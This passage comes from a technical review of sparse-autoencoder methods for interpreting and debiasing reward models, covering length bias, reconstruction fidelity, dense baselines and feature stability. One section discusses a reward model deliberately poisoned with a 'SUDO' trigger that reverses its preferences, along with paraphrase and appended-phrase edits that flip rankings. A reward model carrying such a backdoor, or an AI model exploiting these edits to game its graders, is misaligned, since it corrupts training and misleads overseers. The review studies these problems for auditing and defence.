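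For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder without these extra terms and picked the feature that best matched each attribute. On new pairs, the correlation between feature and attribute averaged 0.26 across all seven attributes, against 0.55 for the supervised version. The correlation for length alone could be higher or lower. The comparison also puts the ordinary autoencoder at a disadvantage because it has only 256 features for a 7-billion-parameter model, with half active at a time. The dictionaries of Riggs and Brinkmann are far larger and sparser. A dictionary of 256 features has little room for a separate length feature.

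A feature that tracks an attribute may not give the right direction for removing that attribute's influence. Like *HARVE*, *BiasReducer* edits the value head, w_r, by subtracting λ times its component along a chosen direction. Using the feature's own dictionary direction raised accuracy on three benchmarks by about half a point on average. Using the covariance between the feature's activation and the final vector raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. This second edit is less specific, because the covariance includes everything that tends to vary with the attribute in real responses. For length, that would include lists, headings and thoroughness.

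For a small Skywork model, the method selected length as the main attribute to correct on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 pairs from real users' votes. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 26.9% at λ = 1, which removes the linear relation between the score and the length feature. It reached 39.3% at the larger λ that the method selected, which penalizes length. But Liu and colleagues built this benchmark from pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. The further gain at the larger λ may only mean that the edit replaced a bias toward long responses with a bias toward short ones.

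Efforts to remove a preference for long answers have left some reward models biased against them, according to *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026). The study used school maths problems, for which a correct answer can be short or long. A language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An older reward model chose the correct answer over the incorrect one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to avoid a preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded.

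Fein and colleagues then averaged the difference between the final vectors for padded and unpadded answers and removed that direction from the activations. On RewardBench 2, this lowered the rank correlation between length and score in the older model from 0.61 to 0.07. In a newer Skywork model, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as one would expect from removing a penalty on padding. (A model that penalizes padding can still have a positive correlation over a benchmark, for instance if the prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores.) So information about length is available at the last token, where the value head can use it, and a single direction captures a good part of its effect. But that direction is an average over many examples, and a sparse dictionary may divide it among many features.

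The way researchers summarise activations adds to the difficulty. Features activate on individual tokens, so researchers must combine these activations to compare them with the length of a whole response. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 0.1 per token in any text. Its total activation is 10 for a response of 100 tokens and 30 for one of 300, so with totals, every feature with a steady rate of activity looks like a length feature. Its average is 0.1 for both responses, so averages hide the difference in length. *SteerRM* suggests extending its method to verbosity, but the method uses averages to rank features, so it would mainly find features for the wording of padded text.

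Length is also hard to change by itself. Riggs points out that shortening an answer may also remove the punctuation at the end of a sentence, which affects the score separately. In the 2,000 solutions studied in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, those with high rewards had a median of 1,211 words and those with low rewards 453. Length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.60, but adding the two signs of a finished solution mentioned earlier raised it to about 0.70. Longer solutions probably score higher partly because they are more likely to be finished.

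A reward model may score longer answers higher without having any feature that represents length. It could do this by adding a little to the score for each list item, example and properly finished sentence. Removing features one at a time would then show many small effects, none of which an analyst would think to label as length.

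## How much of the score the dictionary reproduces

Removing the features known to matter usually closed only part of the score gap between two answers. The rest may come from features that nobody removed, or from reconstruction error, which no list of features could explain. A fidelity test measures how much of the score the whole dictionary accounts for.

### The fidelity test

The researcher runs the reward model twice on each response. The first run is unmodified and gives the score r. In the second, the researcher replaces the activation h with the reconstruction ĥ at every token in one layer, and the later layers use ĥ to compute a score r̂. The researcher doesn't remove any features, so any difference between r and r̂ comes from the reconstruction error.

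There are three useful ways to summarise the differences. The mean change in score is the average of |r − r̂|. The share of reward variance explained is

1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σ(r − r̄)²

where r̄ is the average original score. It equals 1 if the dictionary reproduces every score and 0 if it gives every response the average score. The last measure is the share of preference pairs whose order survives, meaning that the same response scores higher in both runs. A dictionary with no information about preferences would get about 50%.

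These measures can disagree. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the two responses in a pair have unrelated scores. Three kinds of distortion would then give these results:

| Effect of the reconstruction | Mean change | Variance explained | Pairs whose order survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score falls by 1 point | 1.0 | 75% | 100% |
| Every score moves halfway to the average | 0.8 | 75% | 100% |
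| Every score gets a random error with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.8 | 75% | 85% |

The uniform fall has the largest mean change but does no harm, because only the differences between scores matter. Calculating variance explained from the score gaps within pairs would correct for this. The uniform fall would get 100%, and the other two would stay at 75%.

### Errors along the reward direction

Squared error penalizes errors of the same size equally in every direction, but an error's effect on the score depends on its direction. If the dictionary describes the vector that the value head multiplies by its weight vector w_r, an error e changes the score by w_r · e, so an error at right angles to w_r has no effect.

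In the earlier example with three features, the features gave response A a lead of 2.7 points. That assumed a perfect reconstruction. Suppose instead that the errors are e_A = (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and e_B = (0.1, 0, −0.1). With w_r = (1, 0.5, −1), these contribute

w_r · e_A = −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2

w_r · e_B = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

The error term therefore contributes −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 to the gap, and A's true lead is 2.3 points.

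The features overstate the gap between the two scores by 17%, even though the reconstruction is excellent by the usual standard, with a squared error of about 0.3% of the squared length of A's vector and 0.2% of B's. If the features had given A a lead of only 0.3 points, the same errors would mean that B really scored higher. An error of (0.1, 0, 0.1) on A would have the same length as e_A but would leave A's score unchanged. If both responses had the error e_A, both scores would be off by the same 0.2, so the gap would be correct.

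*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the errors of language-model dictionaries as "shockingly predictable", and part of the error is a linear function of the activation. An error in a random direction would have little effect on the score, because in a stream with 4,096 coordinates it would be almost at right angles to w_r. In a reward model, the linear part of the error would change the score by a linear function of the activation, so certain kinds of response could consistently gain or lose points that no feature accounts for. A larger dictionary might not solve this, because the total error appears to level off above zero as dictionaries grow.

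At earlier layers, the gradient of the score replaces w_r, and the errors at different tokens add up. If the error at each of 300 tokens raises the score by 0.003 points, the score rises by 0.9 points in total.

### Measurements by layer

*SteerRM* measures how much Skywork-Reward's score changes when the Llama Scope reconstruction replaces the original activations at each layer, using queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In layers 0 to 9, the absolute change was between 0.65 and 1.14 points. Beyond layer 9, the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude, the change in score became highly variable, and the number of active features spiked erratically.

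Even in the first ten layers, the reconstruction error was a poor guide to the change in score. The mean squared error varied almost 70-fold between layers, from 0.00006 to 0.0041, while the change in score varied less than twofold. (Some of the variation in error may only reflect differences in the size of the activations.)

Whether a change of about one point matters depends on how far apart the two responses score. On the version of Skywork that Nadaf tested, the average gap was 4.5 points for pairs about correctness, 5.2 for verbosity, 6.4 for helpfulness and 9.4 for safety. If the errors on the two responses are independent and follow a bell curve, the typical change in the gap is √2 times the typical change in a score, or 0.9 to 1.6 points, which is 10% to 36% of the average gaps. Errors of this size would keep most of these pairs in the same order but could reverse the close ones.

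This is only a rough comparison. Nadaf used a later version of the model, whose scores may have a different scale, and took the pairs from RewardBench instead of WildChat. *SteerRM* measured the change on individual texts, so its figures don't show how much of the error cancels within a pair.

*SteerRM* does not report how many pairs kept their order, but its formatting experiment provides indirect evidence. The edit in that experiment silenced features and also replaced activations with their reconstructions. On the normal split of RM-Bench, where both answers have the same style, Skywork's accuracy was 74.9% before the edit and between 74.0% and 74.9% after it, whether the researchers silenced 5 features or 50. Reconstructing the edited layers therefore probably lowers accuracy very little.

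Accuracy can stay the same even when many pairs change order, if the reconstruction corrects as many wrong preferences as it reverses correct ones. The edit also skipped special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a text. If the value head reads the score at such a token, the edit was a weaker test of fidelity than editing every token would have been.

### Why the later layers fit badly

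*SteerRM* attributes the dictionaries' poor fit to reward training, but its comparison of the base model and the reward model casts doubt on this. If the close match it reports between the two models holds beyond layer 9, the dictionaries fit the base model just as badly there, and reward training can't be the main cause.

The dictionaries that Riggs and Brinkmann trained on the reward model itself had the same problem. At layer 20, the last one they studied, the dictionary left a very large share of the variance unexplained. Oddly, its reconstructions had a high cosine similarity with the original activations.

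A dictionary's output can have a high cosine with the activations and still explain little of their variance if most of each activation is the same on every text. Suppose every activation is the sum of a constant vector of length 10 and a varying part of length 1 at right angles to it. A dictionary that always returned the constant would have a cosine of 0.995 with every activation and explain none of the variance. Nobody has checked whether this happened at layer 20. If it did, the cosine is the wrong figure to rely on, because two responses differ only in the varying part.

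Riggs and Brinkmann suspect that late activations may not be sparse sums of features, and there is also a plausible reason why. A reward model has to combine many considerations into one number. If fifty features each push the stream a little way along the same direction, they add up to a single component, and its size doesn't show which features produced it. A dictionary could represent that component with a single feature that is active on every response, but the feature would be little more than the score itself.

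### The choice of layer

The public dictionaries fit best in the first ten of Skywork's 32 layers, but the score gap between two responses, as Nadaf measured it, develops mostly near the last layer.

Although the gap appears only in later layers, a dictionary trained on an early layer can still contain useful features. Nadaf's measurement detects only what the model has already written along the reward direction. Early layers may represent a refusal or a wrong answer along other directions before later layers convert it into score.

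A dictionary can have high fidelity without being useful. Before the first layer, the stream contains only token embeddings, so a dictionary with one feature for each vocabulary entry would reproduce every score exactly, but it would explain the score only as a list of tokens. After the last layer, a single feature pointing along w_r could also reproduce every score without explaining any of them. A fidelity figure is informative only alongside the number of active features and some evidence of what they represent.

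Zhang and colleagues avoid the reconstruction problem in SARM by scoring responses directly from the features. For an existing reward model, the remaining option is to train a better dictionary.

### Training the dictionary to preserve the score

The dictionaries in *SAFER*, SARM and Llama Scope all trained without a reward term. Riggs noticed that most features made no difference to the score and proposed training a small dictionary on both reconstruction and reward. The loss could resemble the one that Beigi and colleagues used for their small scoring network, but with the full reward model's scores:

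L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β (r − r̂)²

plus whatever penalty or limit keeps the features sparse. The constant β sets the weight of the reward term.

In the worked example, with β = 1, the error e_A adds 0.02 to the loss for its length and 0.04 for its effect on the score, 0.06 in total. The harmless error (0.1, 0, 0.1) adds only 0.02, so the loss would favor removing e_A. A loss for preference pairs could instead penalize changes in the gap between the two scores, so that the dictionary would not use capacity to correct a shift that is the same for both.

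No published study appears to have trained such a dictionary on an existing reward model. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* mentions a reward-weighted loss as a possible extension but does not implement it.

There is more experience with ordinary language models. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that a feature can matter a great deal for reconstruction without mattering much for what the model does. They inserted the reconstruction into GPT-2 small and trained the dictionary to keep the model's next-token probabilities the same, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In another version they also penalized changes to the activations in later layers. The table compares three dictionaries for layer 6 that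 damage the model's predictions by a similar amount:

| What the training preserves | Features active at once | Features in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output probabilities | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output probabilities and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The dictionaries trained on the output needed at most about half as many active features. But the one trained on output probabilities alone reproduced the later activations much worse than the others, so the model may have reached similar predictions through a different computation. The dictionary's features could then describe a computation that the original model doesn't perform. Penalizing changes to later activations largely fixed this.

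The same problem could be worse in a reward model. A dictionary trained to match output probabilities has tens of thousands of numbers to match at every token, while one trained to match a reward model's score has only one per response. Far more wrong activations can produce the right score, so a reward term would have to be combined with reconstruction and could not replace it.

Training on the output also took Braun and colleagues 2 to 3.5 times as long. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way, which is to train the dictionary normally and add the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20% to 50% of the prediction loss that reconstruction had caused. To balance the two terms, Karvonen multiplied the KL term in each batch by

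α = reconstruction loss / KL loss

which makes them equally large. A reward term could use the same formula with (r − r̂)² in place of the KL loss. That would be convenient, because reward models' scores have very different scales. However, 25 million tokens of responses averaging 250 tokens would provide only 100,000 scores to learn from.

Karvonen's fine-tuning improved predictions, but it had mixed effects on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful a dictionary is for interpretability, improving some results and worsening others. A dictionary that reproduces the score more accurately might likewise be no easier to interpret.

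Text classifiers are more like reward models, because they also judge a whole text. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, trained a dictionary together with a small classifier that had to copy a language model's decisions from a subset of the features. They then replaced the activation after the model's second-last block with a reconstruction from about 20 features and counted how many decisions stayed the same, which is the counterpart of counting pairs whose order survives. These are four of the seven models they tested, with averages over four datasets in per cent:

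| Model | Ordinary TopK dictionary | Dictionary trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9 | 96.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 | 95.9 |
| GPT-J | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| Pythia 1B | 98.1 | 95.9 |

The joint training helped the three largest models most. Of the four smaller ones, two improved slightly and two got worse. Le Bail and colleagues also added a penalty on features that are active too often, so the gains may not all come from the classifier.

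These results are mildly encouraging about late layers, especially for GPT-J, which Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model was built on. But the tasks, sorting news by topic and telling positive reviews from negative ones, had only a few possible answers. A reconstruction can lose a lot of detail without changing whether a review is classified as positive, whereas the ranking of two good responses may depend on a fraction of a point.

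In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) found a similar benefit from training a dictionary jointly with a network that predicts when an image classifier will make a mistake. Skipping the joint training hurt the predictions more than skipping the predictor's separate training. This shows that joint training can make features more useful to a new network, but not that it makes them reproduce the original model's output more faithfully.

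To test the reward term on a reward model, researchers could fine-tune two copies of an existing dictionary on the same responses, one with the term and one without. They would then compare how many pairs each copy keeps in order at the same number of active features. Some of the test pairs should come from a different source than the training data, because the reward term might only teach the dictionary to correct the scores of familiar kinds of text.

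## Whether sparse features tell more than simpler methods

Training a dictionary takes hours of computing, and someone then has to work out what its features mean. Several simpler methods need no dictionary. A researcher can train a classifier on the raw activations, remove a single averaged direction, or look for what the highest-scoring responses have in common.

### The same classifier on raw activations

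*Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports the largest advantage for sparse features. The researchers took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and edited them in ways that shouldn't change which response is better, until the ranking flipped. One method was paraphrasing. They used gradients to find the five most influential token positions in each response and had GPT-4o reword the text there, for up to 15 rounds. A cruder method was to append a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one.

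The researchers then trained a small neural network to tell the flipped pairs from unedited ones. They averaged each response's layer-12 activations over its tokens and gave the network the absolute difference between the two averages. They trained one network on raw activations and another on SAE features. On Anthropic's dialogues, with a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy for paraphrases was 94.6% with the features and 50.9%, about chance, with the raw activations. For appended phrases, accuracy was 93.9% with the features and 68.9% with the raw activations.

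The encoder calculates the features from the raw activations, so it can't add information. But it processes each token before the averaging, so averaged features preserve some differences between tokens that averaged activations lose. Suppose that along some direction, one response has the values 3 and −3 at its two tokens and another has 0 and 0. The raw values average to 0 for both responses. If ReLU first replaces the negative value with zero, the averages are 1.5 and 0.

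The results on appended phrases also suggest that averaging weakens the classifier on raw activations. It missed many of these edits in Anthropic's dialogues, although a search for the ten stock phrases would detect them perfectly. It reached 98.1% on TruthfulQA, where many answers are probably short, so an added sentence makes up more of the average.

The appendix tests further rivals on a reward model that other researchers had deliberately poisoned. The word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses this model's preferences. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Anthropic's dialogues:

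| Classifier and input | Paraphrase | Appended phrases | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, raw activations | 49.2 | 81.0 | 53.3 |
| Two-layer, principal components | 48.6 | 71.1 | 34.5 |
| Two-layer, raw activations | 51.4 | 73.6 | 54.3 |
| Two-layer, SAE features | 92.7 | 98.2 | 92.7 |

The paper concludes that the gain is specific to the sparse features. However, all three comparison methods average the raw activations without first applying a nonlinear step, and principal components are only a linear transformation of those averages. The paper doesn't test an encoder with random weights, the same number of outputs and the same sparsity. If that encoder did nearly as well as the trained dictionary, most of the advantage would come from applying a nonlinear step before averaging.

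The 34.5% is suspicious because, with 1,580 flipped pairs available, a two-way classifier is unlikely to score so far below 50% by chance. One possible cause is the random train-test split. The trigger changes only the prompt, so the original and triggered versions of a pair have almost the same raw activations. If the split separates them, a classifier that memorises the training version will give the test version the wrong label. This would also lower the other dense results. Rerunning the test with both versions on the same side of the split would show whether this happened.

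The width of the dictionary is a less likely explanation. The Llama model's classifier takes 16,384 features instead of 4,096 coordinates, so its first layer has about 2.1 million weights instead of 0.5 million. But the extra baselines in the appendix had a matching number of parameters and still did badly. Extra inputs also help only if they preserve information that the average of the raw activations loses.

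Training the dictionary on Anthropic's dialogues probably helped the features on that dataset, but it can't explain their whole advantage, because they also did better on TruthfulQA. A dictionary trained on web text would give a cleaner estimate of how much the matching data contributed.

The classifier compares flipped pairs with unedited ones, so it could also succeed by recognising GPT-4o's wording, whether or not that wording flipped the preference. When the researchers used Claude to write new paraphrases, accuracy with the features fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, so some of the original performance probably depended on GPT-4o's style. Accuracy with the dense raw activations was 53.5% on the same paraphrases. With new appended phrases, the features scored 83.1% and the raw activations 54.9%. The features therefore transfer better than the raw activations, but the test should also include paraphrases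 that leave the preference unchanged.

Dense activations have done much better elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites work on ordinary language models in which plain logistic regression beat classifiers built on sparse features, including when data were scarce or mislabelled. Liu and colleagues found that the whole hidden state predicted preferences as well as SparseRM's selected directions did. Both methods used the last token's state, so averaging across tokens could not have put the dense version at a disadvantage.

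### Repairing the flipped preferences

The advantage of sparse features was smaller when the researchers tried to restore the correct preferences. They compared two kinds of repair in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. Steering changes an activation inside the reward model, while a learned correction adds a number to the score. The table gives the share of flipped preferences that each method restored in the poisoned model, in per cent:

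| Repair | Paraphrase | Appended phrases | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a dense average difference | 31.6 | 21.9 | 0.8 |
| Suppress 200 random features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Suppress 200 selected features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Learned correction from raw activations | 18.6 | 74.9 | 14.0 |
| Learned correction from principal components | 15.4 | 78.5 | 18.2 |
| Learned correction from SAE features | 26.6 | 92.0 | 21.3 |

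The trigger-word experiment gives the strongest evidence for sparse features. Suppressing the selected features restored nearly every preference, while suppressing random features or the dense direction did little. However, the researchers already knew the trigger and selected the features by comparing texts with and without it. The result shows that a dictionary can isolate a known backdoor well enough to disable it, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find an unknown backdoor.

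For paraphrases, suppressing the selected features worked no better than suppressing random ones. This is probably because GPT-4o stopped rewording as soon as the preference flipped, which left many pairs so close to tied that any disturbance would flip some of them back. Suppressing even random features causes a disturbance, because it replaces the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction.

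The three learned corrections have the same architecture and training loss, so they give the fairest comparison. Sparse features beat the better dense version on every type of edit, by 3 to 14 points. These gains are useful but far smaller than the gap of about 40 points in detecting paraphrases.

### Subtracting one direction

*SteerRM* compared its ten formatting features with a single dense direction per layer. At each layer it edited, the researchers averaged the difference between the activations for Markdown and plain versions of the same answers:

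d = average of (h_Markdown − h_plain)

They then subtracted d from the activations of every text the reward model scored. Without either intervention, the six reward models had accuracies of 66.5% to 70.5% on RM-Bench, averaged over its three splits. Subtracting d lowered accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, while suppressing sparse features left it between 68.1% and 71.5%.

On Skywork-Reward, the subtraction reduced accuracy on the easy split from 88.9% to 20.8% and raised it on the hard split from 47.3% to 81.5%, so the model tended to score the plainer answer higher. Accuracy on the normal split fell from 74.9% to 54.0%, so the model also lost much of its ability to rank answers by content.

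*SteerRM* attributes the damage to entanglement, meaning that the dense direction mixes formatting with information about quality. This may be part of the reason, but the subtraction is a poor way to remove formatting even if the direction is perfect, because it changes plain and formatted texts by the same amount. Suppose a formatted answer has a component of 3 along the formatting direction and a plain one has 1, so the average difference is 2. Subtracting 2 from both gives 1 and −1. The difference is still 2, and the plain answer now has a value that plain text doesn't normally produce. If the rest of the model were linear, both scores would change equally and no preference would change.

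Subtracting at several layers makes this worse. The residual stream carries a difference from one layer to the next, so the average difference at a later layer includes much of what the earlier subtraction already removed. Zeroing a sparse feature avoids this problem because an inactive feature contributes nothing to remove.

A fairer rival would set the component along the direction to its usual value for plain text. If u is d scaled to length one and m is the average of u · h over plain texts, the edit is

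h → h − (u · h − m) u

In the example, both answers end up with a component of 1. The researchers could apply this edit at one layer, or recalculate the direction after each edit, and use separate pairs to choose the edit's strength. Removing an averaged direction can work in a reward model, as it did for length in the older model that Fein and colleagues edited. The comparison in *SteerRM* therefore can't support its claim that effective debiasing requires sparse decomposition.

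The dense steering in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* has the same weakness, since it subtracts five times the average difference from every text. On a Skywork model built on Qwen3, dense steering against appended phrases lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy from 83.0% to 16.9%, while sparse steering lowered it to 57.9%. Against paraphrases, dense steering left accuracy at 82.9%, and sparse steering lowered it to 59.6%. The learned correction on sparse features kept accuracy close to 83% in both cases, which suggests that how a method uses the features matters as much as having them.

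### Reading high-scoring responses

Developers already look at responses that a reward model scores highly, guess what it is rewarding by mistake, and check the guess by editing a response. When Riggs and Brinkmann published their study in 2024, a reader asked whether the same examples and edits would have led to the same explanations without sparse features.

Riggs did not expect the current method to be good at finding unjustified preferences across a large dataset without a starting hypothesis, partly because it had not found all the features that affect the score. But Riggs argued that features could work better than simpler methods on a narrower task. Given a response that scores higher than it should, an analyst can compare it with an ordinary response and list the features whose effects on the two scores differ. The analyst can use the list to form hypotheses and to notice when a test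 edit has accidentally changed something else, such as the punctuation at the end of a shortened answer.

Unlike reading alone, ablating features can measure how much "://" and the slash after ".com" each contribute to the score. Deleting a web address from an answer shows only the total change. But the features isolate an effect only as well as the dictionary separates it from others. Removing the five strongest web-address features did not close the gap in score, whereas editing the text removes the whole address.

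Neither side tested which view was right. Riggs and Brinkmann had listed a related baseline as future work: training probes or other directions directly on the reward to see whether they explain as much of the difference in scores as sparse features do. Researchers could also compare the approaches directly by training a reward model with several planted biases and giving two groups of analysts equal time, one with sparse features and one with only texts and scores. They would count the biases each group found and check how well its explanations predicted the scores of new answers.

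Reading high-scoring answers has shown that reward models score longer answers higher. Studies using ordinary dictionaries have struggled to isolate this preference as a feature. Sparse features might be better at revealing patterns that people rarely think to look for, such as punctuation after "thank you".

### Benchmarks and random dictionaries

Researchers usually judge dictionaries for language models with the SAEBench tests. Chanin checked whether the scores from six of these tests are repeatable, improve as a dictionary trains, and agree with the truth on artificial data whose features are known. Two of the tests, which measure how removing features affects classifiers, failed several checks. One often gave lower scores to dictionaries that had trained for longer, and the other ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

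The most reliable test measures how well a few features can classify texts. It uses 113 datasets, up from five in an earlier version, but still did not reliably distinguish between similar dictionaries. Chanin could not check automated feature descriptions against known features because the artificial data contain no language. This missing check matters for reward models because researchers rely heavily on such descriptions there. None of the reward-model studies discussed here reports SAEBench results for its dictionaries.

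Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether fully trained dictionaries beat partly random baselines. For some baselines, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting weights and trained the rest. In another, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8. The baselines scored close to fully trained dictionaries on automated descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and single-feature classification (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on editing facts in a language model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

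The softer version, which gave the strongest results on several tests, is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the starting one (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is far larger than chance would produce. Completely frozen parts did worse on some tests. With a frozen encoder, for example, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. The results show that the tests are too easy to pass. Korznikov and colleagues interpret them the same way and do not present them as a verdict against sparse autoencoders in general.

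Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying for an audit. The data had 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four dictionary types recovered only 7% to 9% of these features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss rare concepts.

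Zhang and colleagues tried a random encoder as a control in SARM, and Liu and colleagues tried random directions in SparseRM, but both measured accuracy, not whether the outputs had meaningful descriptions. The steering experiment above and *Causal Reward Adjustment* used randomly chosen features from a trained dictionary as controls. This tests how the features were selected, but not whether a random dictionary would contain equally useful ones.

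### Training the dictionary again

Researchers can also write plausible descriptions for features from dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised language model, but those features rarely reappear when they retrain the dictionaries from different starting weights. Retraining is therefore a stricter test than description. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations and counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

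Removing the stable features damaged the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensated for the unstable features being active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as parts of words, capital letters and punctuation. As a group, they covered similar regions of activation space in every run, so the dictionaries seem to have divided the same information in different ways.

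Many of the published reward-model features also respond to surface patterns, such as slashes and asterisks. This is a reason to check whether the features are stable, but they may be, since asterisks are common in chatbot responses and unstable features tend to activate rarely. A feature with little effect on a language model's predictions may still have a large effect on a reward model's score.

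The type of dictionary and the amount of training both affect stability. Gerasimov and colleagues found that L1 dictionaries had almost no unstable features, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK dictionaries. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared TopK dictionaries for a small language model across three runs. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable with 64 active at once, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. Most features in the last group were dead or almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

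With 64 active features, stability was much lower early in training. Among features that recurred in either all or none of the other runs, the share that recurred in all rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Of the reward-model studies compared earlier, the four that trained their own dictionaries used at most about 125 million tokens each, so longer training might have made some of those dictionaries more reproducible. This comparison is rough because two of the four used Gated dictionaries, which neither stability study tested.

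No published study appears to have retrained a reward model's dictionary from different starting weights and compared the features. The closest check kept the dictionary fixed and changed the texts used to choose features from it. When *SteerRM* replaced its 500 synthetic pairs with 500 from RM-Bench, seven of the ten selected formatting features stayed the same. The selection therefore doesn't depend entirely on one set of texts, but a new dictionary might divide formatting into different features.

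Retraining would take little compute for a small reward model, and screening an existing dictionary would take even less. Lim and colleagues used six measurements of a single trained dictionary to predict which features would recur, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours. Contrary to their expectation, features in crowded regions were more likely to recur than isolated ones. If the same holds in reward models, Riggs and Brinkmann's web-address features, whose directions are close together, would be more likely than most to recur.
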